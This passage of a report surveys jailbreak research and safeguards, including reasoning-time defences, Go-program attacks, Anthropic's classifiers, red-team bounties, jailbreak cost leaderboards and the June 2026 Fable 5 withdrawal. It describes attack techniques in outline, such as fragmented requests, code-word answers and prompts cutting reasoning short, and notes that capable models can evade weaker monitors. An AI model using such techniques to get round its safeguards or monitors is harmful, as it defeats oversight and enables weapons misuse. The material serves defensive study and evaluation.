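where c and s depend on the model. For every size they studied, s was less than 1, so an attacker could keep up with a defender while increasing its spending more slowly. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled D would force the attacker to spend only about 41 per cent more.

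With larger models, though, the whole curve moved in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues say that if this continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from small classifiers with one kind of defence. Real developers also filter inputs and outputs, and most real attackers can't read the model's parameters, which the strongest attack in these experiments used.

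### Giving the model more time to reason

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can make them reason for longer without retraining them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning as a defence on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They had reason to look for a new defence. They quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said of work on adversarial attacks that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". They also cite Ren and colleagues, who found that models trained with more computing power tended to do worse on jailbreak tests.

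In the simplest experiments, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text inside a marked section of the prompt. The attacker controlled that section and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. The attacker was more likely to succeed with more effort, but for any fixed amount of effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page that the model was reading.

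More reasoning by the target model sometimes helped the attacker at first. When the goal was to make the model multiply the correct answer by seven, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, apparently because the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. The attack's success rate rose with a little more reasoning, then fell as reasoning increased further.

The defence worked much less well on requests for harmful help. Zaremba and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 25 attempts per request, with feedback after each failure, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Early on, it typically removed the obvious bad intent and asked a more general question on the same subject. An informative answer might still help a criminal without breaking any of OpenAI's rules. The researchers therefore attribute many of these successes to a mismatch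 between the rules and the automated grader.

They compare the model to a judge who applies the law but doesn't write it. More time to think makes the judge more reliable when the law is clear, but doesn't help much if the law has loopholes or if reasonable people disagree about what it forbids. This limits how much reasoning time can help with scalable oversight, which is difficult partly because the overseer may be unable to say exactly what a good answer would be.

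Human red-teamers fared worse than the automated attacker as the target's reasoning increased. Forty of them attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. On average they needed 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers also tried prompts that had worked at one level on the other levels. These succeeded 36 per cent of the time at the lowest level and 19 per cent at the highest. Longer reasoning therefore helped, roughly doubling the number of attempts a human attacker needed, but attacks still succeeded at every level.

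Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tested prompts that push a model to think less, and found o1-mini considerably more vulnerable to them than o1-preview. Developers can watch for this attack because unusually short reasoning is easy to measure.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison with 12 smaller open models. They varied the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in its input about 35 per cent of the time with the smallest budget and about 75 per cent with the largest. Extra reasoning again made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused around 70 per cent at every budget.

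Wu and colleagues then looked at what happens if the attacker can read the reasoning, as users of open models can. A model may write something dangerous while it considers a request and then refuse in its final answer. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1 per cent over 100 tokens and about 80 per cent over 16,000. The experiments showed the same tendency. When the researchers judged the reasoning alone, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent as the budget grew. Robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 per cent across the models.

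These figures overstate the danger in some cases. An attacker who plants an instruction usually wants the model to act on it, and gains little if the model only mentions it while reasoning. But when the request is harmful, the reasoning may contain the information the attacker wanted. Companies can hide the reasoning from users, though Wu and colleagues note that attackers sometimes reconstruct it with carefully written prompts.

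### Superhuman Go programs and the attempts to repair them

KataGo, the Go program that lost 97 per cent of its games to a specially trained attacker, is a test of both thinking time and adversarial training in a system far better than any human. The program searches through possible continuations before each move, so its operators can make it think longer by allowing more search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attacker could beat KataGo even when KataGo ran up to ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

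This need not contradict the capability-gap curve, which predicts that a much weaker attacker will nearly always fail. The attacking program had trained specifically against KataGo, whereas the attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments had to work out how to jailbreak each target as they went along. Finding a flaw may take a great deal of ability or computing power, but once someone has found it, a much weaker player can use it. A measure of general ability doesn't capture knowledge of such flaws. A human red team that can no longer discover jailbreaks itself might still be able to use ones that a machine has discovered.

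The attack exploited KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's developer then added positions from such games to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence by training the attacker further. The new attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. Another strategy exposed a different mistake by leading KataGo to give away two stones.

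In February 2024 the developer added positions from both of these new attacks. The researchers trained another attacker, which used a larger ring and won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo. KataGo was running more than 65,000 steps of search per move in those games.

The repairs had some effect. The last attacker won less often than the original had against the undefended program, and the researchers think adversarial training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But KataGo was still losing to the same general kind of attack about eighteen months after researchers first published it.

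## Tests of the safeguards on deployed models

KataGo had to rely on its training and the search it ran before each move. A commercial chatbot has more protection because the company running it can check inputs and outputs, keep records, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Several groups have tested how well these protections work on models the public can use.

### The path of a dangerous request

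When someone asks a well-defended chatbot how to make a nerve agent, an input classifier checks the request and may block it before the model starts to answer. If the request gets through, the model's refusal training should make it decline. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the answer as it is written and can stop it partway. Companies may also ban users who keep sending such requests, or pay outsiders to report new jailbreaks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

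In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured how much protection some of these layers add. They tried a sample of prompts from a red-teaming contest on a model with different combinations of defences. With no safety training, the model gave a harmful answer 16 per cent of the time. Refusal training lowered this only to 14 per cent. An input classifier lowered it to 2 per cent, and an output classifier to 0.5 per cent.

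A model with no defences answered only 16 per cent of the prompts. This is probably because contestants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that, even when the model didn't refuse, its response often lacked the information the graders were looking for.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow a model to explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A model without refusal training then writes example questions and answers for each category. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms. If a new danger comes up, the company can add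 a rule and generate more examples.

The output classifier estimates the probability that the chatbot's complete answer will be harmful, and updates this estimate after every token. The system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attackers, but it also blocks more legitimate questions, such as those from chemistry students.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 by using a single jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks, and probably at least 3,200. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

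The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would make a chatbot close to useless. Compared with the same model without classifiers, a later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more computing power. It blocked more than 95 per cent of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model without classifiers blocked 14 per cent. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not the later version with the low refusal rate.

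In the contest, an AI grader scored each answer by counting how many points it shared with an unrestricted model's answers. The best-scoring attackers mostly exploited flaws in this grader. Nobody had told them to, but it was the easiest way to earn the money. Some turned the question into a more innocent one, and others got very long answers, which matched more points because of their length.

Partial success is of limited use to a criminal who needs help with every step of making a weapon. In a simplified version of a model that Sharma and colleagues propose, a weapon takes N steps and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting detailed help with each. The chance of getting detailed help with all of them is 0.6^N, or about 0.6 per cent for ten steps. This calculation assumes that success on each step is independent of success on the others, which isn't true of a universal jailbreak.

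### Classifiers that read both sides of a conversation

The original design was vulnerable because one classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. Some attackers scattered a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, and the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to answer in code words, which the output classifier couldn't interpret without the question.

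These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on GPQA, a difficult science exam, but only 32.3 per cent under one disguise and 49 per cent under another. The gap between the disguises suggests that attackers could find one that weakens the model less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust than the original pair of classifiers but used 50 per cent more compute, so the company looked for a low-compute way to decide which conversations needed it. The final system uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations the model already computes, so the probe adds almost no compute. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

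| System | Relative computing cost | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. They found no jailbreak that worked on all eight.

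The new design uses far less computing power, but it reduces refusals by less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, yet their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the older pair is also fairly thin. If the two were equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. By the Poisson formula, the chance of finding one or none would be

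e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 per cent. The contest rules and the models behind the classifiers also changed between tests. There is a better reason to expect an improvement: the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks.

Contestants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table either, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

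### Three thousand attempts without a success

Suppose a red team makes n independent attempts and every one fails. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the upper bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 failures, the bound is about 0.1 per cent.

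If 3,000 independent jailbreak attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, another attacker making 3,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The test can therefore rule out frequent safeguard failures, but it can't show that the safeguards will stop an equally persistent attacker. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many attempts, again with no successes.

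The bound also covers only the kinds of attack in the sample. If the 3,000 attempts were close copies of ten techniques, they would amount to little more than ten independent tests, and the upper bound would be about 26 per cent. That bound would apply to other techniques of the same sort, but not to one that works in an entirely different way. Human red-teamers make the bound harder to interpret, because they learn from their failures and their last attempt may be much better than their first.

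### What a universal jailbreak costs

For its July 2026 leaderboard, FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To count as universal, a combination had to work on at least half the requests in two small trials and then on at least three quarters of 72 requests in one domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

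| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI calculated the average cost of a universal jailbreak by dividing the amount it spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, the average was $24 in the cyber domain, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

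A criminal needs only one jailbreak, though, and ten versions of the same trick exploit only one weakness. *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full technical report, therefore includes a stricter estimate. It assumes an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that proves reliable. It also adjusts for near-duplicates. By this estimate, a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206, and cyber goes from being Grok's cheapest domain to the most expensive of the four in which the random search found anything.

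The figure of over $14,000 comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work is probably below 0.3 per cent. In a space of 100 million combinations, there could still be nearly 300,000 working jailbreaks. This lower bound of $14,000 depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so it is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The real costs for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could differ greatly.

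The automated graders were also strict, missing 23.6 per cent of the jailbreaks that human reviewers judged successful. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76 per cent, barely enough to count as universal. This probably matters more for the weaker models, because reviewers found no successful jailbreaks when they checked 100 random answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

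FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts a prompt based on the target's responses. These can be especially effective against well-defended models, but running them across the whole test would have cost too much.

Other people have jailbroken both of the models that did best. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, and the article appeared five days after the leaderboard's launch. The bounty company 0DIN counted 11 working jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic suspended access to the model in June (*One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11*). It had counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. These findings are compatible because a jailbreak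 can work without being universal, and the two groups tried different attacks.

A company can fix a weakness only if it knows about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a proper route for reporting jailbreaks, and that the two companies' bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks bar participants from telling anyone else without permission. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the developer of Grok about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

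### Break rates in late 2026

Jailbreaks still sometimes work on newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it was 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent.

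If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Banning accounts helps by limiting attempts. An attacker who loses access after ten would succeed about 13 per cent of the time against Astra and 44 per cent against Neon. Each success may also be only a single useful answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak.

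A company can learn little about skilled attackers from the average attempt. In Gray Swan's contest figures for 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. Only about a quarter of the participants ever broke a model, but together they did so more than 157,000 times.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, refused every direct harmful request, but three simple attacks succeeded between 98 and 100 per cent of the time. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It took about 15 minutes to apply and needed no changes.

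DeepSeek also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy. The company can add filters to its own service, but it can't fix copies that other people run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading models, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The UK AI Security Institute thinks strong safeguards on the leading models can give governments and companies a similar amount of time to prepare. The safeguards can't keep a dangerous ability out of reach forever, because others will eventually build it more cheaply.

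### Why some models are harder to break

The UK institute measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. The experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The institute's tests have covered models released up to October 2025, and it has still found a universal jailbreak for every system tested.

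The roughly fortyfold increase comes from only two models, and expert time is a rough measure, as Xander Davies, who works on the institute's red team, acknowledges in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The team already knew of a public attack that worked on the first model, so the 10 minutes partly reflect luck, but it had to invent a new attack for the second.

The institute found little evidence that the improvement came from models becoming more capable. It compared each model's score on GPQA with its resistance to attack in a public contest. More capable models did slightly better on average, but differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

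This is compatible with the capability-gap curve, which predicts that people will find more capable models harder to jailbreak if other things stay the same. Companies put very different amounts of work into their safeguards, and those differences could easily hide a real effect of capability, so a low R² doesn't show that the effect is zero.

The best evidence for the importance of safeguards comes from tests on a single model. Davies reports that jailbreaking it took about five hours for biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's capability was the same in both tests, but its developer had put much more work into the biological safeguards. Progress on biological safeguards may therefore be weak evidence of progress on other safeguards.

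OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6, the trade publication Forkast reports. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and he thinks the field is a long way from stopping a dedicated adversary.

Gleave has worked on the robustness of AI systems for about a decade. Until recently he was fairly pessimistic about defending them against people who want to cause as much harm as possible, but a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, presented him as relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse. He points to strong results from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to new ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning and internal states.

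This is a considerable change from FAR.AI's pessimistic 2023 post, but containing misuse is easier than solving robustness. A company can contain misuse by making attacks slow, expensive and likely to attract attention, even if a determined attacker could eventually succeed. An AI judge that trains another model has to withstand a great many attempts to exploit it, and the model can keep trying without being banned.

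### What the safeguards have to recognise

Nearly every layer depends on somebody being able to recognise harm, either while the system is running or when preparing its training data.

| Layer | What someone must recognise |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Which example answers are harmful |
| Input and output classifiers | Which kinds of request and answer to forbid |
| Probe on activations | Which of its training examples are harmful |
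| Account bans | Which users are trying to get dangerous help |
| Bounties and repairs | Which reported jailbreaks give real help |

Limits that apply to everyone, such as identity checks or a cap on the number of requests, are the main exception. They don't require anyone to judge what the model writes.

Even so, a safety classifier's task is easier than an overseer's. It can block instructions for purifying a nerve agent without determining whether the chemistry is right, because blocking a faulty recipe does no harm. Sometimes it only has to recognise the subject. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage of one OpenAI system only checks whether a conversation is about biology. Knowing that a million lines of code are about banking hardly helps a reviewer decide whether to approve them.

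The tests have the same limitation. FAR.AI's graders check whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is accurate, and the UK institute's measure of compliance doesn't cover accuracy either. This is reasonable for testing whether a safeguard failed, but in scalable oversight the overseer usually needs to know whether the answer is correct.

Judging harm can be difficult even for specialists. FAR.AI had two experts review each of its more technical requests, and in chemistry and explosives they sometimes disagreed about whether a request was harmful or had a legitimate use. The group kept these domains in the test partly because the models identified almost all the requests as harmful.

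Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt their written rules to detect misaligned behaviour by a model as well as misuse by its users. For example, a developer could write a rule against code that contains hidden sabotage and generate examples to train a classifier. The classifier might catch sabotage that a busy reviewer would miss, but its training examples would be limited to what the developer, or the model generating them, can already produce and label.

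Using a weaker model as the monitor is also risky. The UK institute points out that a more capable chatbot can sometimes be easier to attack, because it can talk to a user in a language or code that the monitor doesn't understand. A probe can help because it reads the chatbot's activations and doesn't have to decode the text. But Anthropic's probe still depended on another classifier, which labeled the harmful conversations in its training data.

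## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

People can agree about what a jailbroken model wrote and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Such a disagreement led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, in June 2026. The model was unavailable worldwide for nearly three weeks.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the stricter safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep that ability from the public,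 and Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of these safeguards. With their prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of Amazon's report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

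The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its summary *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they now need a way to check nationality.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

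### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Most of the public information about the government's reasons comes from reporters and analysts. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that Amazon had described a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. It also reported that the White House was worried about China's access to the model. Anthropic, however, describes a bypass of Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would more or less have Mythos 5. The two sides therefore disagreed about how far Amazon had got in defeating those safeguards.

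The accounts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to respond. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The 90-minute claim rests on this one anonymous source close to Anthropic. The article also says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass.

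Anthropic gave its own account that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, and that officials had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and described the vulnerabilities as few, minor, fairly simple and already known.

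The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, leading companies could hardly release any new ones. CNAS's history of recent jailbreaks gives this argument some support. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, and GPT-5.5 was publicly available in June. But a jailbreak can do more damage if the model is better at hacking, so the government had some reason to be stricter with Fable 5.

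### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Cybersecurity is hard to police because defenders and criminals do many of the same things. Anthropic therefore trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which professional security testers also do. They are meant to allow benign uses, such as debugging. The fourth kind is low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block many others.

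Most of the low-risk requests that the classifiers block fall within what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, so the company also blocks harmless requests that are close to the boundary. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 1, and requests above 0.5 are harmful. If the company blocks everything above 0.2, the requests between 0.2 and 0.5 make up the margin. If an attacker then finds a disguise that lowers any score by 0.25, a fairly harmless request drops from 0.4 to 0.15 and gets through, but a harmful one drops from 0.6 to 0.35 and the classifier still blocks it.

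Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model, knowing that this would annoy people with legitimate requests. It sorts jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach:

- **Minor:** The technique unblocks requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but none of the core harmful behaviour.
- **Narrow harmful:** It unblocks some specific harmful behaviour and little else.
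- **Universal:** It unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic considers Amazon's technique minor. On 12 June it had called the technique "narrow", but only to say that it wasn't universal.

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic also asked eight models to produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit, and all eight could, including Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The White House may have worried about China gaining this ability, but a Chinese model already had it.

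Without that comparison, it would be harder to call the jailbreak minor. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so the demonstration looks like something Fable 5 should have refused. The best reason to think the demonstration did little harm is that anyone could have got the same output elsewhere. Anthropic's definitions use the same comparison for vulnerability searches, which count as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find the flaw and low-risk if they can.

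The results of the comparison come from Anthropic alone, although it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. They also cover only the output Amazon obtained. A technique that produced a few simple vulnerabilities might have produced difficult ones if used on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but the weaker models' success on easy examples can't establish that. A fair comparison also has to give every model the same starting information, since a flaw is much easier to find when someone has indicated where to look.

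CNAS says that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5. It also says that, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-step agent tasks within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's technique worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

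### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies them.

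When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so the repair may make little difference to what a user can get with Amazon's prompts. It is more useful as a precaution, because it blocks a technique that someone might have adapted for more dangerous requests.

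Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before officials lifted the controls. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, officials may have lifted the controls more because the review changed their view of the danger than because the new classifier changed the model.

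### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed standard for rating how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early version, which covers cybersecurity, has five levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four criteria.

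| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
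| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain also depends on how reliable the output is. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker needs expertise to identify those three, so the score is lower.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 and scoring ends. Otherwise, scorers add up the four ratings to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow technique had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

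On Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything Amazon's technique unblocked, so the technique would probably stop at that first step, and its breadth and ease of use wouldn't matter. This result favors the company that wrote the draft. The criterion is still sensible, because an attacker gains little from a difficult bypass if a cheaper model will answer the same question. But it matters who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies dispute the severity of the jailbreaks people report to them, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act at all.

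CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models across the industry and judge the risk. It proposes four criteria that differ slightly from those in Anthropic's draft. Universality and "unlocks" roughly match Anthropic's breadth and capability gain, and diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent in the draft. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth seems worth measuring because an agent can carry out an attack as well as describe it.

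Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for about two decades to rate software flaws. That system's base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't change over time, while a jailbreak's score depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell just before then would have given an attacker something no other tool could, but one that finds it today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects it.

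In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, proposed its own rating system, also modelled on the one for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### When no weaker model can produce the same output

Capability gain was fairly easy to judge in June because security experts could read and understand what Fable 5 had written, and testers could ask weaker models for the same thing. Both of these checks might be impossible with a sufficiently capable model.

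Comparison with weaker models is a good way to show that a jailbreak is harmless, but a poor measure of how much harm it could do. If a weaker model can produce the same exploit, an attacker has gained little. If no weaker model can, the exploit may be a major advance or may not work, and somebody has to find out which. Anthropic says that only the most skilled people can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so few people could tell just by reading its output.

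Anthropic could compare a jailbroken Fable 5 with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. If the two did equally well on tasks with known answers, the jailbreak would have released most of the model's ability. The comparison would measure how far the safeguards had failed, even if nobody understood the model's best work, but not how dangerous that work was.

In cybersecurity, evaluators can run an exploit on an isolated copy of the target and see whether it gets in. They don't have to understand the exploit, just as nobody has to follow a proof that Lean has checked. The test is incomplete because the exploit may also do things the evaluators didn't look for, and it may not work on other systems. Other fields lack even this test. If a model describes a way to make a virus more dangerous, evaluators can't safely create the virus to see whether the method works.

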